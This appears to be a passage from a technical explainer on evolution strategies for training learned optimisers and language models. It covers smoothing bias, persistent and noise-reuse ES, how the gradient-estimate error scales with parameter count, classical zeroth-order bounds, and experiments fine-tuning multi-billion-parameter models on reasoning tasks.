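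*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that if the noise vectors all have nearly the same length, the ES estimate approaches a finite-difference estimate as the population grows. A finite-difference estimate divides the change in score by the distance moved. This result is compatible with the account above, though it seems to contradict it, because the differences span the full length of the perturbation and so still measure the average slope over a wide cloud. Lehman and colleagues contrast ES with traditional finite differences, which use tiny steps to find the slope at a point, and they agree that ES behaves much like those when σ is small.

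### How small must σ be?

The length of a perturbation depends on the number of parameters, d, as well as on σ. Each of the d entries of σε is about σ in size, so by Pythagoras the vector's length is about σ√d. With a million parameters and σ = 0.01, nearly every copy lies about 10 units from θ.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, worked out what this means for the gap between J and f as d grows. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

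- Around θ there is a ball of fixed radius in which f has a gradient that changes gradually. Between two points at distance r, the gradient differs by at most L·rᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1 and L does not grow with d.
- Everywhere else f may have jumps and kinks, but f and its gradient grow no faster than some fixed power of the distance from the origin.
- The lengths of θ and of ∇f(θ) do not grow with d.

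If σ then shrinks faster than d^(−1/2), the difference between ∇J and ∇f is of order (σ√d)ᵃ, which goes to zero. The copies are so close to θ that f is nearly linear across them, so ES follows the ordinary gradient on average.

If σ shrinks exactly in proportion to d^(−1/2), the update stays nonlinear. In the example with ½x₁(x₁² + … + x_d²), the bias is then about ½, however many parameters there are. Sarkar and colleagues show that if σ shrinks more slowly, the expected update can grow without limit, even for smooth cubic functions with bounded coefficients. A smaller learning rate would keep the steps finite but would not fix their direction, which by then comes mostly from the third-order terms. This does not happen for functions whose third-order contributions to tr H cancel.

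Sarkar and colleagues needed this analysis for EGGROLL, a form of ES that perturbs large models efficiently. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, it draws two thin random matrices, of sizes m × r and n × r, and multiplies them to make the perturbation. With r = 1, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. The resulting perturbation is not Gaussian, so EGGROLL uses the formula for ∇J only as an approximation.

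Under stricter conditions, EGGROLL also provably approaches the true gradient as d grows, even with r = 1. The Hessian must exist near θ and change at a bounded rate L_d, and L_d(σd)² must go to zero. If L_d falls like 1/d, as theory suggests for some very wide networks, this adds no new restriction on σ. If L_d falls only like d^(−1/2), σ must shrink faster than d^(−3/4). For a model of fixed size with bounded scores, the error from using thin matrices falls in proportion to 1/r.

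The values of σ in actual experiments are nowhere near the safe side of these thresholds, at least at face value:

| Experiment | Parameters (d) | σ | σ√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimiser, Metz and colleagues (2019) | about 1,000 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Walking humanoid, Lehman and colleagues | about 167,000 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Digit classifier, Dailey and colleagues | 60,000 | 0.04 | 10 |
| Language model, Dailey and colleagues | about 7 billion | 0.001 | 84 |

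Given these numbers, we cannot assume that f is linear over the cloud. They do not, however, put the experiments in the divergent regime. The theorem describes a sequence of ever larger problems, so no single run belongs to any regime. It also holds the length of θ fixed, whereas the parameter vector of a real network can be very long, and a perturbation of length 84 may be small by comparison.

Dailey and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to train Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles. They saved checkpoints during training and made 300 perturbed copies of each at several values of σ, the perturbation size. At the start of training, a larger σ spread the copies' scores out but hardly changed their mean. After 500 updates, copies made at the training value of σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. For much of the run, none of the 30 copies in an update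 outscored the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

The expression for J helps explain this. Near a peak the curvatures are mostly negative, so every copy loses a similar amount, roughly σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures. Standardising the scores removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between directions. When Dailey and colleagues scored the same 300 directions at different values of σ, the scores at large and small σ were mostly positively correlated, though less so the further apart the two values were. The direction that improves the cloud was therefore related, but not identical, to the one that improves the model.

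With a smaller σ of 0.0001, some copies did beat the unperturbed model, but training made much less progress because the differences between copies were too small to distinguish from noise in the measured scores. The error of the estimate also grows with the number of parameters, whatever σ is.

### Using short unrolls without the truncation bias

When θ is a set of meta-parameters and the inner run has T steps, each pair of copies needs 2T steps before the outer loop can update θ once. Truncated ES instead updates θ after each window of K steps. It starts both copies of a pair from the same saved state, scores them over the window, and then moves the saved state forward with the unperturbed θ. The method ignores θ's effect in earlier windows, so it has the same bias towards short-term gains as truncated backpropagation.

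*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* shows that a little bookkeeping removes the bias. In persistent evolution strategies (PES), every copy keeps the state of its own inner run from one window to the next, along with a running sum ξ of all the noise it has received. For each window the outer loop does the following:

1. It draws fresh noise ε for each copy, in antithetic pairs.
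2. It continues each copy's inner run for K steps, using θ + σε.
3. It adds ε to the copy's running sum ξ.
4. It multiplies the copy's score for this window by ξ, averages over the copies, divides by σ and updates θ.

At the end of the inner run, the states and the sums start afresh.

This works because the value of θ in each window can be treated as a separate variable (θ₁, θ₂, …), and the full derivative of a score is the sum of its derivatives with respect to these variables. Multiplying the score by the noise from one window estimates the derivative for that window, so multiplying it by the sum of the noise estimates the full derivative. Noise from later windows can be left out because it cannot have affected the score.

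Suppose an inner run has two windows, θ is a single number, and the score in the second window is 3θ₁ − θ₂. Raising θ hurts immediately but helps more later, and the full derivative is 3 − 1 = 2. Truncated ES perturbs only θ₂, so it gets −1 on average and moves θ the wrong way. The PES estimate from one antithetic pair is

(ε₁ + ε₂)(3ε₁ − ε₂) = 3ε₁² + 2ε₁ε₂ − ε₂²

The squares average to one and the product ε₁ε₂ averages to zero, so the estimate is right on average.

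The PES experiments included a less trivial problem of the same kind, called influence balancing. A single parameter feeds into a chain of linked variables, with a positive sign at some points and a negative sign at others, so its short-term and long-term effects on the loss are opposite. Backpropagation through windows of 1 or 10 steps failed to converge. PES with 1,000 copies did almost as well as an exact method that carries derivatives forward through the whole run.

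The researchers also trained the learned optimiser of Metz and colleagues on a small image classifier, with inner runs of 1,000 steps and windows of only 4 steps. PES reached a lower average training loss than truncated ES and gave more consistent results from different starting points. When the task was to tune a learning-rate schedule for a digit classifier over runs of 5,000 steps, truncated ES converged to a poor schedule and PES found a good one. PES also worked when the score was validation accuracy, which changes in jumps and so gives backpropagation no useful gradient.

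Gradient-free methods can reduce the need for a substitute meta-objective. They can also target the final loss while working in short windows, by scoring each step on the change in loss since the previous step. These changes add up to the final loss.

The drawback of PES is its variance. In the two-window example, its estimate has a variance of 24. The truncated ES estimate, −ε₂², has a variance of only 2 but points the wrong way. In a small language-modelling test, the variance of PES fell slightly as the researchers first cut the run into more windows, then rose in proportion to the number of windows. For functions that software can differentiate, they reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100 by using backpropagation for the most recent window.

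Two groups independently found a simpler solution in 2023. They draw the noise once at the start of an inner run and keep it until the end. Li, Harrison and colleagues call this noise-reuse ES in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023). In the example, the estimate becomes ε(3ε − ε) = 2ε², which still averages to 2 but has a variance of 8 instead of 24.

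Li and colleagues proved a general version of this result for every method that redraws the noise at a fixed interval, assuming that the difference between the two scores of a pair is linear in the noise. Redrawing adds a term to the variance that is proportional to d and to the squared differences between the gradient contributions of the separate stretches. In the example, the contributions are 3 and −1, so the extra term is (3 + 1)² = 16, which is the gap between 24 and 8. If the noise never changes during a run, there is only one stretch and the term disappears. Keeping the noise fixed reduces the variance most where early and late effects conflict, which is also where truncation does the most harm.

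Reusing the noise also changes the objective. PES improves the average score of runs in which the meta-parameters jump at random from one window to the next, which never happens when people use the finished optimiser. With noise reuse, each copy keeps its meta-parameters fixed, as a real optimiser does, and the objective is the same J as in full-length ES. Neither method follows the exact gradient of f unless f lacks the higher-order terms that cause the bias, as when f is quadratic.

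Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023) arrived at almost the same algorithm in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*. For quadratic problems, they give the variance of a paired estimate as (d + 1) times the squared length of the gradient, regardless of the number of windows. On influence balancing, ES-Single worked with as few as 4 copies, while PES needed about 1,000. They also trained a learned optimiser on a small clothing classifier for 5,000 inner steps in windows of 10. ES-Single did much better than truncated ES, which failed because of its bias, and PES, which did poorly because of its variance.

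However, Vicol and colleagues measured slightly lower variance for PES when they divided a run into 10 to 100 windows. This does not contradict the proof by Li and colleagues, which concerns the estimate from one randomly chosen window. Vicol and colleagues added up the estimates from all the windows of a run, and fresh noise has an advantage in such a sum because independent errors partly cancel.

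Li and colleagues tested their method, noise-reuse ES, on a learned optimiser with 1,762 meta-parameters, which trained a clothing classifier for 1,000 steps and was scored on validation data. PES took 5 times as long as noise-reuse ES to reach the same loss, and full-length ES took 9 times as long. Truncated ES did not reach that loss during the experiment. Each noise-reuse update needed 200 inner steps in total, a fifth of one full run, because different copies worked on different parts of their runs at the same time.

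Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a running "half cheetah". Truncated ES failed on both, and PES failed on the cheetah. Full-length ES solved both, but even with perfect parallel computing it would have taken about 10 times as long as noise reuse on the swimmer and 60 times as long on the cheetah. Spreading the same amount of computation over many short windows can also give a less noisy estimate than one full run. They prove this for cases where reducing the losses in different windows requires broadly similar changes to θ. That is plausible for many problems, but less so for parameters such as a constant learning rate, where a higher value may reduce early losses and a lower value may reduce late ones.

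The proofs for PES and noise reuse also assume that θ stays fixed throughout an inner run. In practice the outer loop changes θ after every window, so by the fiftieth window each copy's state has been shaped by 49 older versions of θ. A small outer learning rate limits the resulting error but slows training. Li and colleagues saw little sign of this error in their experiments, where noise-reuse ES overtook full-length ES even though full-length ES keeps θ fixed throughout each run.

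## How does the estimation error grow with the number of parameters?

ES estimates can be right on average even when each one points almost entirely in the wrong direction. Each estimate has a component along the gradient and a random component along each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to it, where d is the number of parameters. For a fixed number of copies, the error therefore grows with the square root of d. This matters little for a learned optimiser with a thousand meta-parameters, but a great deal for a language model with billions of parameters.

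### The error for a linear score

Suppose the score is linear in the parameters, with gradient g, and the outer loop tests N independent noise vectors in mirrored pairs. The pair with noise vector ε then gives the estimate ε(g·ε) for any σ.

We can rotate the axes so that the first one points along g. Rotation does not change the distribution of ε, so the component of ε along that axis, u, is still a standard normal number, and g·ε = ‖g‖u, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. On the first axis the estimate is ‖g‖u², which averages to the correct value, ‖g‖. On each of the other d − 1 axes the estimate is ‖g‖u times another independent standard normal number, which averages to zero but has a mean square of ‖g‖².

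Averaging over N pairs leaves the means alone and divides the variances by N. The first axis then has variance 2‖g‖²/N and each of the others has ‖g‖²/N, so the mean squared length of the whole estimate is

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² · [1 + 2/N + (d − 1)/N] = ‖g‖² · [1 + (d + 1)/N]

Dividing the useful part by the total length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

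cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + d/N)

For an update rule with 1,000 meta-parameters and N = 1,000, the cosine is about 0.7, so each unit of movement along the gradient comes with about one unit of sideways movement. For a language model with 7 billion parameters and N = 30, the cosine is about 0.00007. Dailey and colleagues point out that such a model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement.

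The useful part is quite accurate even in the second case. With N = 30, its standard deviation is √(2/30), or about 26% of its mean, regardless of d. No single sideways entry is large, and the error is large only because there are 7 billion of them. This sideways movement is harmless if the score is linear, but it can lower the score if the score is curved.

### Checking the formula on a real network

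Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured the error directly in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a digit classifier with 3,274,634 parameters using an evolution strategy, and at every update they computed the true gradient on the same 50 images. With 10,000 copies per update, the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient averaged 3.9% and hardly changed over 2,000 updates. They needed about 274,000 copies to reach 20%.

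The formula gives 5.5% and 28% for those populations if every copy tests a new direction. If the copies came in mirrored pairs, they tested half as many directions, and the formula gives 3.9% and 20.0%. The paper does not mention pairs, so this explanation is a guess. The growth with N fits the formula in either case. The population rose 27-fold, which should multiply a small correlation by about 5, and the measured correlation rose by a factor of 5.1.

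The ES network still learned from estimates with a 3.9% correlation. After 2,000 updates it classified 96.99% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.69% for the same network trained with gradients. Ordinary training also follows an imperfect direction, since the gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced ES with the true gradient plus random noise, scaled to give the same correlation. The two learning curves were almost identical, down to their small fluctuations, so at their small σ of 0.002, ES behaved like gradient descent with added noise. The noisy gradient takes much less compute than ES, so they used it to predict the results of longer training. After 40,000 updates, a 4% correlation gave 98.39% accuracy and a 20% correlation gave 98.99%, while the plain gradient gave 99.11%. On this task, a very rough estimate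 of the gradient's direction was enough to get most of the accuracy, and the 0.6 percentage points gained by going from 4% to 20% correlation require a population 27 times as large.

### Why small learned optimisers suit ES

When ES trains a learned optimiser, d is the number of meta-parameters. The formula does not depend on the size of the model that the optimiser trains, so it gives the same estimation error for a rule with 197 meta-parameters whether the rule trains a digit classifier or a language model. The table applies the formula to several systems.

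| What ES adjusts | d | Cosine at N = 1,000 | N for a cosine of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimiser, Metz and colleagues (2022) | 197 | 0.91 | 8 |
| Learned optimiser, Li and colleagues | 1,762 | 0.60 | 73 |
| Digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues | 3.3 million | 0.017 | 136,000 |
| Language model, Dailey and colleagues | 7 billion | 0.0004 | 290 million |

The 2019 optimiser of Metz and colleagues, with roughly 1,000 meta-parameters, falls between the first two rows. The 2016 LSTM had about 5,000, judging from its two layers of 20 units. ES would give it a cosine of 0.4 at N = 1,000, although its designers trained it by backpropagation. All of these are small enough for ES to find a good direction with a practical population size. A rule with a million meta-parameters would have a cosine of only 0.03 and lose most of that advantage.

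The formula also has no term for the length of the inner run, whereas the error of a backpropagated meta-gradient can grow exponentially with that length. The comparison assumes that the score is roughly linear across the cloud of copies and that noise does not overwhelm it.

Perturbing fewer parameters at a time does not stop the error from growing with the number of parameters. Suppose the outer loop divides the parameters into K equal blocks and perturbs one block per copy. Each copy then has K times fewer irrelevant directions, but each block also gets K times fewer copies, and for a linear score the two effects cancel. In practice, Zhang and colleagues got somewhat worse results than this. They needed 50,000 copies with 5,000 perturbed parameters each to match 10,000 copies with all parameters perturbed. However, the time needed to combine the noise vectors fell from 90 seconds to 1.4.

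Another approach is to test more directions with the same amount of computation. MeZO, a popular gradient-free method for language models, tests one direction per update on a whole batch of examples. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the B examples in the batch its own perturbation, which requires no extra passes through the model. The main term of its variance bound is then proportional to (d − 1)/B. The benefit depends on how closely the examples' gradients agree. If the cosine between two examples' gradients averages c, the B perturbations are equivalent to cB + 1 − c directions, which is B if the gradients all point the same way and one if they are at right angles.

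Using better directions raised average accuracy on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 75.6% with MeZO to 78.6%. But at that size, even 16 fully useful directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.00004, so the estimate is still very poor.

Mi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fast LLM Fine-Tuning Through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations*, reduce d itself. At regular intervals they estimate the gradient from random probes, keep its leading directions in each weight matrix, and perturb the model only along those directions until the next estimate. This lowers the variance, but between estimates the updates miss any part of the gradient outside those directions.

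### Standardised scores fix the length of the step

In plain ES, the step shrinks as the differences between the copies' scores shrink. Standardising the scores removes this link. If four copies score 10, 11, 12 and 13, their standardised scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 give the same four numbers, even if the differences are due to chance.

The squares of N standardised scores always add up to N. In a space of many dimensions, the noise vectors are also nearly at right angles to one another, and each has a length of about √d. By Pythagoras, their weighted sum therefore has a length of about √(Nd). ES multiplies this sum by α/N, so every step has a length of about

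α√(d/N)

The scores affect the direction of the step but have almost no effect on its length. Dailey and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with α = 0.0005 and N = 30, which gives steps about 7.6 units long. If the score is linear and has no noise, the useful part of the step averages α, or 0.0005 units. If the scores carry no information, the useful part is zero, but the step is still about 7.6 units long.

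Standardised ES does not slow down by itself when there is nothing left to learn. The parameters keep moving in a random walk, and the drift researchers have measured in language models closely matches one. Engineers cannot detect this from the size of the updates. A better check is to score the unperturbed model at every update, which adds only one evaluation to the 30 already required for the population.

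Dividing by the spread has less effect on the direction. The spread of a small population is random and depends on the same perturbations as the estimate, so dividing by it is not quite the same as using a constant learning rate. Tan and colleagues show that, in their method, this changes both the expected progress along the gradient and the variance. The relative change falls like 1/B, apart from a small term that depends on how many parameters share the gradient. With few examples this can destabilise training, and they recommend at least 16 per batch. They also add a small constant to the spread, which limits the step when all the scores are nearly equal.

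### Noise in the scores

So far the only source of error has been the random choice of directions, but the scores can also be noisy. A learned optimiser's score depends on the tasks, the starting parameters and the batches of data in the inner run, so the same meta-parameters can score differently in two runs.

Write ν for the standard deviation of this noise. On a linear score, a perturbation of scale σ changes a copy's true score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖. The correlation between the measured score and the copy's movement along the gradient is therefore

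c = σ‖g‖ / √(σ²‖g‖² + ν²)

As σ shrinks, the real differences between copies shrink too, but the noise stays the same size. Plain ES divides by σ, which magnifies the noise, so the length of the estimate grows without limit. With standardised scores, the length cannot grow, so the useful part of the estimate shrinks to c times what it would be without noise.

The next table shows the effect for ‖g‖ = 1, ν = 0.01 and N = 30. The last column uses an approximation from Dailey and colleagues for the chance that one standardised step improves a linear score.

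| σ | Correlation c | Chance that a step helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | over 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 71% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 52% |

At the smallest σ, a step is barely better than chance. As a rule of thumb, single steps are reliable only when c is at least about 1/√N, or 0.18 for 30 copies.

A score can behave as if it were noisy even when nothing about the measurement is random. In the Sudoku experiment, the language model always gave the same answers for the same parameters. But when Dailey and colleagues moved the parameters along a random line, accuracy jumped up and down over distances much smaller than a normal perturbation. These jumps appeared in the curves for both 800 problems and 50. They do not reflect the score's overall trend, so they act as noise for ES. This is why the training runs with a σ of 0.0001 made so little progress.

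For learned optimisers, the outer loop can remove much of the noise by giving both copies in a pair the same starting parameters and the same batches, so that noise affecting both equally cancels in the difference. This may work less well in long, chaotic inner runs, where the two copies can diverge even though they share their data.

On a linear score the best σ would be as large as possible. On a curved one, a large σ adds another kind of noise, because the copies' scores then differ according to how much curvature each happened to meet. For a quadratic score, Dailey and colleagues calculate the best compromise as

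σ* = (2ν² / tr H²)^(1/4)

where tr H² is the sum of the squared curvatures. Four times as much noise calls for a σ only twice as large. When they trained the Sudoku model for 300 updates at different values of σ, the results were worse at both ends of the range, as the formula would suggest. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the success of their small σ to the absence of noise in digit classification, and expect noisier problems to need a larger one.

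But a larger σ also moves the smoothed objective further from the score of the unperturbed parameters. Designers who want ES to optimise something close to the score they wrote therefore need a smaller σ and more evaluations. Averaging each score over m independent runs divides ν by √m, so making σ ten times smaller while keeping the same correlation takes a hundred times as many runs.

### What the classical bounds rule out

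The linear calculation concerns a single update. Older results in optimisation theory cover the whole search, and their bounds also grow with the number of parameters, d. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) prove that random gradient-free methods usually need at most d times as many iterations as standard gradient methods. A convex function has no separate valleys, so going downhill always leads to the lowest value.

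The proof first appeared in a 2011 working paper, Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*. For a smooth function with d parameters, the method measures the slope along one random direction per iteration and moves along that direction. The squared length of this gradient estimate is on average up to d + 4 times that of the true gradient, so the method has to take steps about d times shorter to avoid overshooting. In a test on a quadratic function, the standard gradient method took 7,654 iterations to reach a given accuracy, while the random method took about 31,000 times d, or roughly 4d times as many. Nesterov suggests that the extra factor of four comes from the cautious step size that the theory required.

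*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) adds randomness in the data. At each iteration the method draws a random sample, such as a batch of data, and scores two points on that same sample. If the parameters lie in a bounded region and the gradients have bounded average size, the error after k iterations is at most proportional to √(d/k), compared with 1/√k for a method that sees the gradient of each sample. Because the error falls only in proportion to 1/√k, the extra factor of √d again means that the method needs d times as many iterations to reach the same error.

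In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) study strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and assume independent noise in every score. For large T, no method that sees only T scores can guarantee an expected error below a constant times √(dν²/T), where d is the number of parameters and ν² is the variance of the noise. Methods that see noisy gradients reach an error proportional to 1/T on such functions.

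The table gives the number of iterations or scores needed for an error of e, leaving out constants.

| Result | Assumptions | From scores | From gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | smooth, convex, exact scores | at most d/e | 1/e |
| Duchi and colleagues | convex, both scores use the same sample | d/e² | 1/e² |
| Jamieson and colleagues | strongly convex, new noise in every score | at least d/e² | 1/e |

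Nesterov's result is an upper bound, so it does not rule out faster progress. Duchi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, up to constants and sometimes a logarithmic factor. This means no method that uses pairs of scores can avoid the penalty on every convex function in their class.

The bound of Jamieson and colleagues shows that better ways of measuring finite differences cannot close the gap with methods that use noisy gradients. But it does not apply if both copies share the same noise, and Jamieson and colleagues warn against comparing results from the two settings. Without noise, gradient-free methods can match the convergence rate of gradient methods, up to a factor that grows as a low power of d. The same paper gives an algorithm that uses only comparisons of which of two points scored better. Its dependence on d is worse than in the lower bound, but its error falls with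 T as fast as the bound allows, so knowing the size of a difference as well as its sign does not improve the rate in T.

The jagged objectives of learned optimisers are not convex, so the guarantees for convex functions do not apply to them. Nesterov's results for non-convex functions are weaker and bound the number of steps needed to reach a point where the gradient is small. For smooth functions, the bound grows in proportion to d. For functions that may have kinks but no jumps, it grows in proportion to d³ and applies only to a smoothed version of the function. With 1,000 meta-parameters, d³ is a billion, but the bound is an upper limit and real searches may need far fewer steps.

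The lower bound of Jamieson and colleagues describes the hardest functions in a class. The proof uses bowl-shaped functions that curve equally in all d directions, with the lowest point near one of a huge number of possible corners. To find that point, a method has to learn something about every parameter from noisy scores. The bound does not rule out fast progress on a score that depends mainly on a few directions, which may be the case when a language model has already learned most of what a task requires. Researchers nevertheless took such results, and this bound in particular, as evidence that ES could not scale to very large models.

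## Why does gradient-free training work on billion-parameter language models, and when does it fail?

Evolution strategies (ES) can train a language model with 7 billion parameters using only 30 perturbed copies per update, although many researchers had read the classical bounds as ruling this out. As the theory predicts, each update points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. This seems to do little harm because movement in an irrelevant direction lowers the score only if the score curves there, and a pretrained language model's score seems to curve very little in almost every direction. But training from scratch has needed far more copies per update, and a pretrained model can lose some of its gains if the updates go on for too long.

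### Training a whole model with 30 copies

Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO in 2023. At each update, it scores two copies of the model, perturbed in opposite directions, and moves the model along that line towards the better copy. This only requires running the model, so it avoids the memory backpropagation needs. Sarkar and colleagues count MeZO among several methods that reported results comparable to full fine-tuning, which trains all of a pretrained model's parameters further on a task. But *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes MeZO's results as no better than other baselines.

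MeZO trained models on examples with correct answers. Qiu and colleagues turned to reasoning tasks, where the model writes a long answer and the score depends on the result. Their version of ES makes 30 perturbed copies of the model, with noise of σ = 0.001, then standardises the scores and updates every parameter. Earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million parameters. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed of each perturbation and regenerate the noise one layer at a time. They left out mirrored pairs, Adam and other common refinements to test the basic method alone.

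Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared ES with three reinforcement learning methods, PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which sample answers and use gradients to make the high-scoring ones more likely. They used the same ES settings for every model, but tuned the learning rate and penalty strength for reinforcement learning separately for each model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

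| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES came first on all seven models, but the small leads are hard to interpret. On the smallest Qwen model, ES won by 0.9 points, while two implementations of GRPO differed by 12.5 points (0.5% and 13.0%). The 7B and 8B results are more convincing because ES's lead was larger than the spread among the reinforcement learning runs.

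ES performed about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder problems of the MATH dataset and compared three ES checkpoints with three published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The original model averaged 26.5% over five benchmarks, the ES checkpoints between 45.6% and 48.3%, and the published models between 40.8% and 49.6%. One of the published models had used different training data. Some of the benchmarks are also very small: AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap between the ES checkpoints that scored 20.0% and 33.3% on it is four problems.

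ES also raised a 3B model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and a 14B model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%. Qiu and colleagues give no reinforcement learning results for either task.

Most of this evidence comes from Cognizant AI Lab, whose researchers also wrote or co-wrote the two main attempts to explain it. Other groups have confirmed that ES can train language models to reason, but they mostly make more modest claims about how it compares with reinforcement learning. Sarkar and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford and Mila, describe their method, EGGROLL, as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats ES as a distinct approach rather than just a weaker, memory-saving substitute for GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*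 (2026) criticises the original study for relying largely on one dataset, and reruns that study's code against GRPO on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems.

### What sideways movement costs

Consider a loss with gradient g and Hessian H. If plain ES moves the parameters by −ηĝ, where ĝ is the estimated gradient and η the learning rate, the expected change in the loss is, to second order,

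−η‖g‖² + (η²/2) · E[ĝᵀHĝ]

For N independent perturbations, each giving an estimate of the form ε(g·ε), the last factor is

E[ĝᵀHĝ] = (1 + 1/N) · gᵀHg + ‖g‖² · tr(H)/N

The gᵀHg term is the increase in loss from overshooting along the gradient, and it is almost the same in ordinary gradient descent. The tr(H) term is the increase in loss from moving sideways, where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. This term does not contain d, the number of parameters, because d cancels when the squared length of the sideways movement, about ‖g‖²d/N, is multiplied by the average curvature, tr(H)/d.

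For example, a billion-parameter model might have a curvature of 1 along 100 directions, which contain the whole gradient, and a curvature of 10⁻⁸ along all the others. Then tr(H) is 110. With N = 30, the best learning rate is about 0.21, compared with 1 for gradient descent, and each ES step makes about a fifth as much progress. If the curvature were 1 along all billion directions, the best learning rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and each ES step would make about 33 million times less progress than gradient descent.

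Researchers summarise how concentrated the curvature is by an effective rank. Two definitions are in use, and both assume here that no curvature is negative:

r₁ = tr(H)/‖H‖

r₂ = (tr H)²/tr(H²)

‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. If k directions are equally curved and the rest are flat, r₁ and r₂ both equal k. They differ when the curvatures are uneven. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 100 and a thousand others each have a curvature of 1, r₁ is 11 and r₂ is 110.

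The ratio r₁ measures how much slower ES is than gradient descent. Gradient descent can safely use a learning rate of about 1/‖H‖, and ES has to divide that rate by about 1 + (r₁ + 1)/N. With 30 perturbations and an r₁ of 30, ES needs only about twice as many steps as gradient descent, whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. Dailey and colleagues use r₂ to help predict how far the perturbed copies score below the original model.

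The calculation changes a little when ES standardises the scores, as it does in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. The length of the step is then fixed, so the cost of sideways movement no longer shrinks with the gradient. For a score, with H now standing for its downward curvature, Dailey and colleagues find that one update improves the model by about

αρ‖g‖ − α² tr(H)/2N

Here α is the learning rate, and ρ is the correlation between a copy's score and how far its perturbation moved it along the gradient. As training nears a peak, ‖g‖ falls, which shrinks the first term, while the second stays the same. Progress stops when the two terms are equal, which happens before the model reaches the peak.

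### Is a language model flat in most directions?

Evidence that fine-tuning needs few directions predates the ES results. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that training in a low-dimensional set of directions can be as effective as training in the full parameter space. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite a more extreme case where researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters.

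This does not fully explain why ES works, because ES moves every parameter at every step, whereas a method that changes 13 parameters leaves the others alone. ES therefore needs changes in the other directions to be harmless as well as unnecessary. Changing a few parameters could be enough to reach a good solution even if the model is very sensitive to changes in the rest.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that the other directions are nearly flat. They hypothesise that a small set of strongly curved directions governs improvement, and that this set does not grow in proportion to the model. Studies of other large networks have often found a few large curvatures near trained solutions and many others close to zero. Liang and colleagues tested a consequence of their hypothesis rather than measuring the full set of curvatures in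 their own models.

One study tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, science questions and common-sense language understanding. It used 240 perturbed copies for each combination of model, task and perturbation size to estimate how much the best of N copies would improve on the original. At a perturbation size of σ = 0.0003, the gain rose quickly with N, then levelled off at around N = 30 to 40, and the larger models did not need larger populations. The study concludes that good perturbations do not become rarer as models grow.

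The levelling-off is weak evidence about language models, because the best of N random draws improves slowly in almost any setting. If gains follow a bell curve, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.0 and the best of 100 is only 2.5. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the levelling-off is generic.

The existence of good perturbations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because half of all random directions improve a linear score, whether there are ten parameters or ten billion. This is already far from the picture that Liang and colleagues contrast their result with, in which improvement lies in one rare direction. The classical difficulty is that every perturbation also moves the model sideways, across the slope. The experiment does support the idea that this sideways movement lowers the score only slightly. A copy gains or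 loses about σ‖g‖ from the slope and loses about σ²tr(H)/2 from curvature, so the best of 30 can beat the original only if tr(H) is not too large compared with ‖g‖. At small σ this held for all four model sizes.

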